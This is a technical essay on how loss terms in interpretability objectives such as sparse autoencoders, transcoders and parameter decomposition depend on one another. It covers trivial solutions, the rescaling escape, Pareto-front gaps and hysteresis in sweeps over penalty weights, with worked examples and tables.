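# How loss terms depend on one another in interpretability objectives

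## What the loss terms are and how one can depend on another

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers try to break a network into parts that a person can examine one at a time. Individual neurons are poor candidates because each one often responds to several unrelated things, and a computation is often spread over many of them. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary model that re-expresses the network in different parts. This model is trained to minimize a weighted sum of a few numbers, called loss terms. One term measures how far the new description departs from the original, and another measures how many parts it uses on each input.

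Some of these terms mean little in isolation. For example, the number of parts in a description is lowest when there are none, but a description with no parts describes nothing. The count is informative only when something else keeps the description accurate. The literature has no common name for this relation, so we call the parts count a *dependent* term and whatever gives it meaning the *enabling* term or constraint.

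### The methods and what they minimise

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in an activation vector, the list of numbers a network holds at some layer while it processes one token of text, and puts out an approximation of the same vector. Between the two sits a longer vector, the code, most of whose entries are zero. Each entry belongs to a latent: a learned direction, together with the strength at which it is present on that input. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, computed the code as $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the output as $\hat{x} = M^\top c$. They then minimised

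$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|c\|_1 .$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The L1 penalty $\|c\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries. It is a smoother substitute for L0, the number of nonzero entries. The weight, or coefficient, is $\alpha$.

Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly evaluates the sum on a batch of inputs and adjusts each parameter slightly to lower it. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so $\alpha$ sets how strongly the sparsity term affects each update relative to the accuracy term. Only the ratios between weights affect where the minimum lies, so many objectives leave one term without a coefficient. According to *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the sparsity a penalty will produce can't be predicted in advance, and hitting a target takes repeated searches over the coefficient. A TopK activation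 instead fixes the sparsity directly by keeping the $k$ largest latents and setting the rest to zero. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used TopK with $k$ at 32, 64 and 128, and without a sparsity penalty.

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but a different target. It takes the input to one of the network's layers, usually an MLP (the block that processes each token position separately), and predicts that layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs on the squared error of that prediction plus an L1 penalty on the code. A transcoder therefore describes what happens between two points in a network, whereas an SAE describes what the network holds at one point. A cross-layer transcoder, as defined in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), reads one layer's input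 and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later MLPs. The per-layer transcoders in that paper had codes of 163,840 latents each.

Parameter decomposition works on a network's weights instead of its activations. It takes a trained network and some data to run it on, and splits the weights into components that add up to the original. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the earliest method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Its faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. For its minimality loss, training picks the $k$ components with the largest estimated influence for a given input, runs the network on those alone, and compares the output with the original network's. A simplicity loss penalises active components that span more layers or more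 independent directions than they need.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which each read one input direction and write one output direction. For each input, a small network predicts every subcomponent's causal importance $g$, a number from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random factor between $g$ and 1 and penalises any change from the original network's output. A subcomponent with $g = 0$ can therefore be removed fully, partly or not at all, and the output has to stay the same in every case. Another loss term pushes $g$ towards zero.

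The successor method, VPD, also searches for the most damaging factors instead of relying on random ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and on average 205 were active at each token position. The VPD objective has five weighted terms.

### How a term comes to depend on something else

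A loss term is *vacuous* if it can reach its minimum in a solution that reveals nothing about the network under study. Sparsity alone is clearly vacuous, and so is reconstruction alone. Suppose a dictionary has twice as many latents as the activation vector has coordinates, the ratio Cunningham and colleagues used in their main interpretability comparison. Its latents could be the positive and negative directions of each coordinate axis. For every nonzero coordinate, one latent of the pair then fires at exactly the right strength, and the sum returns $x$ with no error. This dictionary only lists the coordinates the researcher started with. In an SAE, reconstruction and sparsity each keep the other from being vacuous.

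In the simplest kind of dependence, a trivial solution satisfies one term and another term must rule it out. An all-zero code, for example, satisfies a sparsity penalty. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, write the SAE output as a constant vector plus a combination of latents. If every latent is zero, only the constant remains, and the best constant is the average activation. The average error then equals the variance of the data, so any lower average error rules out the all-zero code. In circuit discovery, the search for the subset of a network's parts that produces one behaviour, the sparsity penalty is instead the term that rules out a trivial solution. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a loss on the change in output when a mask of numbers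 from 0 to 1 scales the model's parts. A mask of ones keeps the whole model and so trivially satisfies that loss, but an L1 penalty on the mask excludes it.

Rescaling can lower a loss term without achieving the term's purpose. Halving every number in the code and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the L1 penalty, but the same number of latents fire. The reconstruction term doesn't prevent this, because the output is unchanged. The L1 term therefore depends on a constraint, such as the fixed length that Cunningham and colleagues imposed on the dictionary directions. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists a penalty on parameter size and a TopK rule as other ways to solve this problem.

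Dead latents are a problem with the loss's gradient rather than its minimum. ReLU is flat below zero, so if a latent's pre-activation is below zero on every input, a small change to its encoder weights leaves its output at zero. The reconstruction error then has no gradient with respect to the latent's weights, even if using that latent could lower the error. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features and two latents. One latent fires on both features and outputs their average, and the other never fires. Every gradient is zero, although the loss is 1 and a correct assignment would bring it to 0. The usual fix is to add another loss term. In the version that *SoftSAE* (2026) describes, this term trains the inactive latents to fit the error left by the active ones. SPD has a similar flat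 region in the function that keeps causal importance between 0 and 1, and Bushnaq and colleagues gave that region a slight slope to make training more stable.

Sometimes a term counts only once another term's error is below some tolerance. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a minimal circuit only relative to a test of faithfulness, for example that the divergence between the circuit's output and the model's stays under a threshold $\tau$. Their basic algorithm starts from the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the remaining circuit still passes. A circuit that fails the test cannot be minimal, however few parts it has. A weighted sum of terms can only approximate this rule. The pruning objective in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), for example, includes a term that falls to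 exactly zero once the right answer outscores a wrong one by a set margin, after which only the other terms shape the circuit.

Only the trivial solution and the rescaling make a term strictly vacuous. A dead latent keeps training from reaching the term's minimum, but that minimum is still meaningful. A tolerance concerns whether a low value of the term is worth interpreting.

Loss terms can also depend on one another in a chain. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) predicts that its main term, used alone, will make every unit die, that a second term on the variance will keep the units alive but allow duplicates, and that a third, on correlations, will remove the duplicates. An enabling term only excludes the empty answer. Tang and colleagues, for example, found solutions with practically zero reconstruction loss whose latents matched none of the true features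 in their synthetic data. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026), on making models forget chosen facts, says that reconstruction in the standard SAE objective keeps the code informative and sparsity concentrates it, but neither explicitly favours latents that separate a target concept from its background.

### Why this is more than a trade-off

Most descriptions of these objectives speak of a trade-off. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues remark that the properties they want can trade off against each other, and that the weights express how much one cares about each. This is true but incomplete, because one term can also depend on another to be meaningful. In an ordinary trade-off, both terms stay meaningful at every weight. For instance, some SAE variants sum the reconstruction errors obtained with several values of $k$. Shifting weight from the small $k$ to the large one makes the small-$k$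 reconstruction worse, but each error still measures the same thing, even at weight zero. In such a case, a bad choice of weights can at worst give a lopsided result.

Reconstruction and an L1 penalty trade off against each other only over part of the range of $\alpha$. There, increasing $\alpha$ makes the code sparser but increases the error, and both numbers describe a working dictionary. When $\alpha$ is zero, the list of coordinates is as good a solution as any. When $\alpha$ is large enough, the empty code minimizes the loss, and its perfect sparsity score is worthless. The weight therefore affects both which kind of solution training finds and how good that solution is, and a researcher cannot separate these effects by looking only at the weighted sum.

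### What "faithful" refers to

The enabling term is often called faithfulness, a word with several meanings. In APD and SPD it means that the components sum to the original weights, which we call parameter faithfulness. VPD guarantees this by adding an extra component equal to the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. A separate loss term keeps that difference small.

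In circuit discovery, faithfulness means that the selected parts reproduce the model's behaviour, usually within a tolerance. Whether they do depends on what the researcher substitutes for the parts left out, such as zeros or average values. Braun and colleagues point out that components that sum to the original weights must reproduce the model's behaviour when all of them are present, but components that reproduce the behaviour need not sum to the original weights, because different weights can behave identically. Dunefsky and colleagues use "faithfulness loss" for a transcoder's prediction error, which also measures behaviour, but for a single layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) repeats a caution from the researcher Chris Olah that a transcoder may predict the layer's output accurately without using the same internal mechanism.

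Mechanistic faithfulness, as Bushnaq and colleagues define it for VPD, is a stricter requirement. The important components must reproduce the output when combined with any subset of the unimportant ones. If two components cancel each other, removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important.

A toy network from Hadad and colleagues shows how much the two standards can differ. Six nodes feed an exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Node $v_1$ carries the input $x_2$; $v_2$ and $v_3$ both carry $x_1$; $v_4$ and $v_5$ both carry $x_1 \oplus x_2$; $v_6$ is always 0. The duplicates cancel and the network outputs $x_2$, so the smallest circuit that reproduces its behaviour is $v_1$ alone. Under the VPD standard (a comparison that appears in neither paper), the smallest acceptable set has five nodes, because removing only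 one of $v_2$ and $v_3$, or only one of $v_4$ and $v_5$, makes the output wrong. Minimality scores of one and five are both correct here because each is relative to a different enabling condition.

Lamsiyah and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" even more broadly, to mean whether an explanation identifies computations that the original model actually uses. They discuss a case where an edit changed a model's answer as intended, but through a pathway that had been inactive before the edit. No loss term measures faithfulness in this sense directly, and VPD's ablation test is a proxy for it.

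### Terms, trivial solutions and what excludes them

The table covers the three method families and circuit pruning. "Masked reconstruction" is the output error when SPD or VPD scales subcomponents down.

| Method | Loss term | Trivial solution it permits | What rules this out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Reconstruction error | Latents that copy the coordinates | Sparsity penalty or TopK |
| SAE | L1 penalty | All-zero code | Reconstruction error |
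| SAE | L1 penalty | Shrunken code, enlarged decoder | Limit on decoder length |
| Transcoder | Output error | Dense imitation of the layer | Sparsity penalty or TopK |
| Transcoder | L1 penalty | All-zero code | Output error |
| APD | Parameter faithfulness | One component holding the whole network | Simplicity |
| APD | Minimality | One component holding the whole network | Simplicity |
| APD | Simplicity | All components zero | Parameter faithfulness |
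| SPD, VPD | Parameter faithfulness | Any rank-one split of each matrix | Masked reconstruction with importance minimality |
| SPD, VPD | Masked reconstruction | Causal importance 1 everywhere | Importance minimality |
| SPD, VPD | Importance minimality | Causal importance 0 everywhere | Masked reconstruction |
| VPD | Frequency minimality | Causal importance 0 everywhere | Masked reconstruction |
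| Circuit pruning | Output divergence | Keeping the whole model | Penalty on the mask |
| Circuit pruning | Penalty on the mask | Empty circuit | Output divergence |

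## Why a small change of weight can change the kind of solution

A single latent is enough to show both a gradual and a sudden response to a weight. Suppose an input has strength $x > 0$ along the latent's direction, which has length one, and the code consists of one number $a \ge 0$. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on the L1 penalty, the $\alpha$ of the SAE objective above. With half the squared error, the form that Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) use in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, the loss is

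$$\tfrac12 (x-a)^2 + \lambda a .$$

Its derivative with respect to $a$ is $a - x + \lambda$, which equals zero at $a = x - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $x$, that value is negative, and the loss only rises as $a$ increases from zero. The minimum is therefore at

$$a = \max(x - \lambda,\, 0).$$

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. A latent of strength 1 has activation 0.9 at $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.5$, and 0 from $\lambda = 1$ upwards. The activation falls continuously, by the same amount that $\lambda$ rises, until it reaches 0.

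Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, did this calculation for an SAE whose squared error is divided by the number of coordinates $d$. With a penalty weight $c$, every activation comes out too small by $cd/2$, and any feature weaker than that disappears. For the SAEs they trained on the small language model Pythia-70m, $c$ was 0.002 and $d$ was 512, so the formula gives a shortfall of about 0.51. The reconstructions were indeed too short, averaging less than 90% of the original length in every layer but the last. However, a feature's shrinkage depended on how often it fired in their measurements, which the formula doesn't predict.

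An L0 penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for any nonzero activation, whatever its size. If the latent is on, shrinking it does not lower the penalty, so $a = x$ and the loss is $\lambda$. If it is off, the loss is $x^2/2$. The latent therefore keeps its full activation until $\lambda$ passes $x^2/2$, then drops straight to zero, which is called hard thresholding. For example, a latent of strength 1 keeps an activation of 1 up to $\lambda = 0.5$ and then drops to 0.

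Zheng, Fan and Lv (2016), in *High-Dimensional Thresholded Regression and Shrinkage Effect*, give both rules for linear regression with orthogonal inputs. They write the L0 weight as $\lambda^2/2$, which puts their threshold at $\lambda$. *Compressed Sensing Recovery via Nonconvex Shrinkage Penalties* (2015) writes the weight as $\lambda$, which puts the threshold at $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, as here. This difference is easy to miss when comparing papers. The same weight also has different effects under the two penalties. A latent of strength 3 stays nonzero up to $\lambda = 3$ under L1 and $\lambda = 4.5$ under L0, while a latent of strength 1 stays nonzero up to $\lambda = 1$ under L1 but only $\lambda = 0.5$ under L0.

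*Wavelet methods in statistics* (2007) describes a drawback of each rule in signal processing. Soft thresholding biases large values by $\lambda$, and hard thresholding is unstable near the threshold. At $\lambda = 0.5$, inputs of 0.99 and 1.01 give activations of 0.49 and 0.51 under soft thresholding (L1), but 0 and 1.01 under hard thresholding (L0).

A jump in one latent on one input does not by itself change the kind of solution. Suppose the latent's strength varies evenly between 0 and 2 across inputs. Under L0, the share of inputs on which it stays on is $1 - \sqrt{\lambda/2}$. This share falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 2, because the jumps on different inputs happen at different values of $\lambda$. A whole dictionary changes abruptly only if many of these jumps happen together.

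### Comparing whole solutions

Every trained solution has an average reconstruction error $R$ and an average sparsity cost $S$, and its total loss is $R + \lambda S$. This example uses four made-up solutions, with $R$ scaled so that the empty code has $R = 1$. Solution A reconstructs perfectly but has a high sparsity cost, and solution C is the empty code.

| Solution | $R$ | $S$ | Loss at $\lambda=0.1$ | at $0.4$ | at $0.64$ | at $0.65$ |
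|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.0 | **0.20** | 0.80 | 1.280 | 1.300 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.24 | **0.66** | **0.996** | 1.010 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | **1.000** |
| D | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.176 | 1.185 |

Each total loss, plotted against $\lambda$, is a straight line with intercept $R$ and slope $S$. The lines for A and B cross where $2.0\lambda = 0.1 + 1.4\lambda$, at $\lambda \approx 0.167$. The lines for B and C cross where $0.1 + 1.4\lambda = 1$, at $\lambda \approx 0.643$. So A has the lowest loss when $\lambda$ is below about 0.167, B when it is between 0.167 and 0.643, and C when it is above 0.643.

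Moving $\lambda$ from 0.64 to 0.65 therefore replaces a working code with an empty one. $R$ rises from 0.1 to 1 and $S$ falls from 1.4 to 0, but the lowest total loss rises only from 0.996 to 1.000, so someone who watches only the total would miss the collapse.

D is not the best solution at any value of $\lambda$, because it beats B only when $\lambda$ is above 1 and beats C only when $\lambda$ is below 0.444. It is still on the Pareto front, since no other solution in the table matches or beats it on both terms. Someone who wanted a code sparser than B but not empty would have to choose D.

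Solutions like D arise when parts are useful only in combination. Suppose a computation needs two components, each of which adds 1 to $S$. With both, $R = 0$; with one, $R = 0.9$; with neither, $R = 1$. Keeping one component beats keeping both only if $\lambda > 0.9$, and beats keeping neither only if $\lambda < 0.1$. No $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions, so as $\lambda$ rises past 0.5, the best solution changes from keeping both components to keeping neither.

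### The part of the front that weights cannot reach

A plot with $S$ on the horizontal axis and $R$ on the vertical axis shows why D never has the lowest total loss. All points with the same total loss lie on a straight line of slope $-\lambda$, and minimising the loss means sliding that line towards the origin until it touches only the last available solution. At $S = 0.9$, the segment from B to C has height 0.421. D is above it, at 0.6, so any line of slope $-\lambda$ through D has B or C below it. If D's error were 0.4 instead, D would have the lowest total loss between $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\lambda \approx 0.667$.

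*ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard term *unsupported* for a front solution that no weighted sum can produce. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) state the general result in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, a study of how computers design load-bearing structures. If all weights are positive, any minimiser of the weighted sum is on the Pareto front. For the converse, take the set of all achievable combinations of loss values, along with every combination worse than one of these. If this set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, then every front solution minimises the weighted sum for some choice of weights. Otherwise, there may be parts of the front that no weights reach. The standard reference for this limitation is Das and Dennis (1997), *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums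 of objectives*, and *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) traces it back to Koski in 1985.

An SAE satisfies the condition when its dictionary is fixed and its codes are chosen freely, because squared error and the L1 penalty are then both convex functions of the codes. In actual training the dictionary changes too, and the output depends on products of decoder entries and activations, so the condition is no longer guaranteed. Degrave and Korshunova (2021) stress this point in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*. Knowing that a loss is convex in a model's output reveals little about the front, because the front depends on the set of losses the model's parameters can achieve.

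*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) proves that weighted sums can miss part of the front in linear networks that share a hidden layer between several regression tasks. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task reaches its best loss at once, whatever the weights. If it has fewer, the tasks compete for capacity, the achievable losses form several intersecting surfaces, and weighted sums generally can't reach the whole front. The solutions they miss tend to be the balanced ones, where two surfaces meet. This gap can therefore appear without any nonlinearity in the network, though the proof doesn't show that SAEs have it.

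Hu and colleagues suggest randomising between solutions as a remedy. In the example above, using B on 9 of every 14 inputs and C on the rest gives $S = 0.9$ and $R \approx 0.42$, which is at least as good as D on both counts. This doesn't help interpretability much, because 5 of every 14 inputs would have no description. Limiting one term is a more natural way to get D, since D has the lowest error among solutions with $S \le 1$.

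The shape of the front also determines how the best solution moves as the weight changes. Seoane and Solé (2015), in *Multiobjective Optimization and Phase Transitions*, distinguish several shapes:

- On a convex front whose slope takes every negative value, the solution moves smoothly.
- If the front stops at an end where the slope is still finite, the solution arrives there smoothly and then stays put as the weight keeps changing. The single latent with an L1 penalty behaves this way. Its front is $R = \tfrac12(x - S)^2$, which has slope $-x$ where $S = 0$, so the latent stays at zero for every $\lambda \ge x$.
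- If the front has a cavity, the solution jumps across it and skips everything inside.
- A straight front is a borderline case, in which all solutions tie at one critical weight and the extremes win on either side.

The example of a straight front looks a lot like a vacuous term. It is a simple model of language that weighs the speaker's effort against the hearer's. On one side of the critical weight, the best language uses a single word for every object, which takes the speaker no effort but gives the hearer no information. On the other side, the best language has a different word for each object. A small change of weight across the critical value switches the optimum from one language to the other.

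### When the weight goes to zero

Since the sparsity term can be vacuous, one might give it a very small weight so that accuracy comes first. *Penalty-based Methods for Simple Bilevel Optimization under Hölderian Error Bounds* (2024) describes the ideal version of this, lexicographic optimisation, which fully optimises one objective and then uses the other to choose among the optima. Sparsity, the dependent term, would then only break ties between solutions that are optimal for accuracy, the enabling term.

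A fifth solution, E, with $R = 0$ and $S = 3$, would tie with A at $\lambda = 0$, even though E's code is heavier. At any positive weight A beats E, and below $\lambda \approx 0.167$ it also beats the other solutions. In this example, a small weight therefore gives exactly the lexicographic answer, which minimizes reconstruction loss first and uses sparsity to break ties. The opposite limit, where sparsity comes first, is useless because only the empty code qualifies, which leaves no ties for reconstruction to break.

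A small weight often gives only an approximately correct solution. The single latent with an L1 penalty has activation $x - \lambda$, so it falls short of $x$ at every positive weight. Squared error is flat around its minimum, so lowering $a$ from $x$ by $\lambda$ adds only $\lambda^2/2$ to the error term while reducing the penalty by $\lambda^2$. With the absolute error $|x - a|$, the minimum would be at exactly $a = x$ for every $\lambda$ below 1. *Convergence, Duality and Well-Posedness in Convex Bilevel Optimization* (2025) credits Friedlander and Tseng with the general condition for convex problems, which is that a small weight gives an exact solution if and only if the version with a hard constraint has an optimal dual multiplier, roughly a finite penalty rate for breaking the constraint.

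Noise causes a more serious problem because it removes the ties. Suppose some of the variation in the activations is noise. A does not fit the noise and has an error of 0.02, while E's heavier code fits it too, giving an error of 0. E now has the lowest loss when $\lambda$ is below 0.02, and A has the lowest loss only when $\lambda$ is between 0.02 and about 0.133. Making the weight too small now moves the solution away from the intended one.

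*Sparse Regularization with $l^q$ Penalty Term* (2008) proves a version of the limit that allows for noise. As the noise and the weight shrink to zero in the right proportion, the solutions approach the one that fits the noiseless data with the smallest penalty. The bound on the remaining error contains the noise level divided by the weight. With the noise fixed at 0.01, reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.001 raises that ratio from 0.1 to 10, and the bound stops being informative. SAEs usually have this problem, because their reconstruction error doesn't go to zero on real activations.

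Imprecise training has a similar effect. If a run stops with its total loss still uncertain by 0.001, then at $\lambda = 0.01$ we can't distinguish two equally accurate codes whose unweighted sparsity penalties differ by less than 0.1. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, that threshold rises to 10. A very small weight may therefore be correct in principle but have almost no effect on the code that training produces.

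### Three causes of a sudden shift

The best solution changes from B to C at $\lambda \approx 0.643$, where C's total loss becomes lower than B's. Training that always found the best solution would switch between them at that weight, whether a researcher was raising or lowering $\lambda$.

Gradient descent only follows the slope from wherever it happens to be, so it can remain in a solution after a better one has appeared elsewhere. In that case the shift comes later, when the local minimum that held the run disappears. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) analyse this in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, using linear networks with an L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared network weights. In a network with $L$ layers, this acts on the strength $a$ of each learned feature as a penalty on $a^{2/L}$. Two layers give an L1 penalty, and therefore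 soft thresholding. Four layers give a square root, and for a feature of strength 1 the loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-a)^2 + \lambda\sqrt{a}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda = 2\sqrt{a}\,(1-a)$. The active solution has a lower loss than $a = 0$ until $\lambda \approx 0.544$, where $a = 2/3$, but it remains a local minimum until $\lambda \approx 0.770$, where $a = 1/3$. If the weight is raised slowly and each run starts from the last solution, the feature therefore stays active well past the point where dropping it would give a lower loss. Once the feature has dropped to zero, lowering the weight again doesn't bring it back. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so $a = 0$ is a local minimum at every positive weight, and a run without noise never leaves it.

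This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Ersoy and Wiesner find that, at every depth from three layers up, the losses become equal at a lower weight than the weight at which the local minimum vanishes. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise reports that shallow networks enter the trivial regime continuously and deeper ones abruptly.

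Training time can depend heavily on the starting point. Ersoy and Wiesner trained a three-layer network on data with two features, with the L2 weight at 0.32. From random starts, the network found both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). Starting from a solution trained at 0.361, which had lost one feature, it took about 5,500 epochs to recover that feature. Starting from an empty solution trained at 0.43, it took more than 10,000. The randomness of training on small batches eventually let these runs escape their starting solutions, and the time this took grew exponentially with the inverse of the learning rate. The regime a weight appears to belong to can therefore depend on how long the network is trained.

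*Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner, 2025) reports jumps in an ordinary nonlinear network too. The researchers trained a classifier of handwritten digits, then raised the L2 weight in small steps, continuing each time from the previous solution. They saw five large jumps, at which the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. The curve was the same for three different starting networks and for a learning rate ten times higher, so the jumps are reproducible. However, an upward sweep can't show whether they came at the point of equal loss or later. The paper notes that the jump typically comes later.

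De Weer and colleagues found a similar structure in their engineering problems. Each local optimum traces its own local front as the settings vary, and the true Pareto front consists of pieces of these local fronts. The true front can have a gap or a cavity where it switches from one local front to another. A sweep that always starts from the previous solution may keep following the old local front after another has become better.

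Finally, training can fail to reach the best solution even when that solution has not changed. Dead latents are the usual example in SAEs. Chaudhry and colleagues generated synthetic activations from 1,024 known directions, using 16 at a time. When the directions were unrelated, all the SAE types they tested worked reasonably well. When the directions had a large component in common, over 95% of the latents in TopK SAEs died at typical sparsity levels. In a variant with an extra squared penalty and adaptive L1 weights, about 41% died. A good dictionary existed in both cases, since the data were generated from one. But a single-layer encoder may not have been able to compute the right codes for it, so poor optimisation may not explain all of the dead latents.

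A run can also end at a solution like D because training failed to reach the lowest point of the loss, which is the only point the theorem about unsupported solutions covers. Degrave and Korshunova argue that gradient descent can't settle inside a smooth cavity, because the points there are saddle points and the run moves on towards one end. But a run can get stuck at an isolated solution if all the solutions around it are worse, and *A multiobjective optimization approach to statistical mechanics* (2013) notes that designs inside a cavity may be metastable in this way. So finding D after training at some weight doesn't show that D is the best solution at that weight.

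### Telling the causes apart

The check that takes the least compute needs no further training. Once $R$ and $S$ are known for each saved solution, its total loss at any other weight can be calculated as $R + \lambda S$. Suppose a run at $\lambda = 0.5$ ends in the empty code C, with a loss of 1, and another run in the sweep found B. At this weight, B's loss is $0.1 + 0.5 \times 1.4 = 0.8$. The run at 0.5 therefore failed to find a better solution that exists, and its collapse is not evidence of where the best solution changes.

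There is also a consistency test for a whole sweep. Let solution 1 be the best at $\lambda_1$ and solution 2 the best at a higher weight $\lambda_2$. Then

$$R_1 + \lambda_1 S_1 \le R_2 + \lambda_1 S_2 \quad\text{and}\quad R_2 + \lambda_2 S_2 \le R_1 + \lambda_2 S_1 .$$

If we add the two inequalities, the $R$ terms cancel, leaving $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(S_2 - S_1) \le 0$, so $S_2$ can't be larger than $S_1$. If $S$ is larger at the higher weight by more than the measurement noise, at least one of the two runs did not reach its best solution. This test works only if $S$ is the sparsity measure used in the loss. For example, an SAE trained with L1 can have more active latents at a higher weight even if both runs reached their best solutions.

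Distinguishing the remaining cases requires new runs at weights near the shift, some started from random initializations, some from the solution found at the next lower weight, and some from the solution at the next higher weight.

| Cause | Total losses near the shift | What the new runs do |
|---|---|---|
| The best solution changes | The old and new solutions cross at the shift | All starts switch at about the same weight |
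| A local minimum disappears | The old solution is already worse before the shift | Runs from the lower weight keep the old solution past the crossing, then lose it even with small training steps; runs from the higher weight switch elsewhere or not at all |
| Training misses the best solution | A saved solution beats the fresh run at the same weight | Runs from a neighbouring solution reach a lower loss than fresh ones; seed, learning rate or training time changes the result |

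Curvature gives some further evidence that a minimum is about to disappear, because the loss flattens in at least one direction before it does. Ersoy and colleagues tracked the curvature of the digit classifier's error, excluding the penalty, and saw it turn negative in some directions as a jump approached. Measuring curvature takes a lot of compute on a large model, and dead latents make the result harder to interpret because they also produce flat directions.

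If an SAE starts from the solution at a higher weight and every latent in that solution is dead, the code will stay empty at any lower weight, including weights at which B would be clearly better. In that case, a run that starts from the solution at a lower weight, or from a fresh initialization, is a more informative test.

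## Reconstruction and sparsity in sparse autoencoders

The ReLU SAE that most later designs modify has separate encoder and decoder matrices and two bias vectors:

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Latent $i$ has a pre-activation $z_i$, an activation $f_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$, which is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The loss is the one from the first section, with $\lambda$ as the weight:

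$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1 .$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the coordinate-copying dictionary from the first section is a perfect solution, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$, but an activation vector with 512 nonzero coordinates makes 512 latents fire. Training without a penalty needn't produce exactly this dictionary, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the dictionary it does produce is not much use. They swapped activations between sentences to change the name that Pythia-410M would predict. Sparse dictionaries required fewer swaps than principal components (the directions of greatest variance), but a dictionary trained without the penalty did not.

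The penalty alone gives the all-zero code. It doesn't involve $W_{\text{dec}}$ at all, so the dictionary would also keep its random initial directions.

Even together, the reconstruction and sparsity terms become vacuous if the dictionary can grow without limit. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide SAE can reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per input, by having a latent for every direction. This lookup table also minimises the L1 penalty among exact reconstructions. If the decoder bias is zero and every $d_i$ has length one, the triangle inequality gives $\sum_i f_i \ge \|x\|_2$ for any exact reconstruction, and a single latent pointing along $x$ reaches that bound. The limit on the number of latents is therefore an enabling constraint too, although it never appears in the loss.

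### The rescaling escape

As the first section showed, shrinking the code and lengthening the decoder directions by the same factor lowers the L1 penalty without changing the output. For example, dividing the encoder weights and $b_{\text{enc}}$ by 10 and multiplying every decoder direction by 10 reduces a penalty of 30 to 3.

The factor can be larger than 10. With a factor $s$, a solution with error $R$ and penalty $S$ has loss $R + \lambda S/s$, which approaches $R$ as $s$ grows. The coordinate-copying code has $R = 0$, so its loss approaches zero. Without a further constraint, the objective has the same lower limit as reconstruction error alone, and a larger $\lambda$ can be offset by a larger $s$.

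The older remedy is to fix the length of each decoder direction at one. Gao and colleagues rescale the directions after every training step. They also remove the part of the gradient parallel to each direction, because the Adam optimiser otherwise interacts badly with the rescaling. The drawback is that both operations must be repeated at every step.

The alternative, from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), is to weight each activation by the length of its direction:

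$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|_2 .$$

Dividing $f_i$ by 10 and multiplying $d_i$ by 10 now leaves the penalty unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that this makes a constraint on the decoder unnecessary. The two remedies define essentially the same problem, since any SAE can be rescaled to unit-length decoder directions without changing its output, and the weighted penalty then equals the ordinary L1 penalty. Training differs because the weighted penalty also acts on the decoder, shortening the direction of any latent that fires. Both remedies keep the shrinkage derived in the previous section as soft thresholding.

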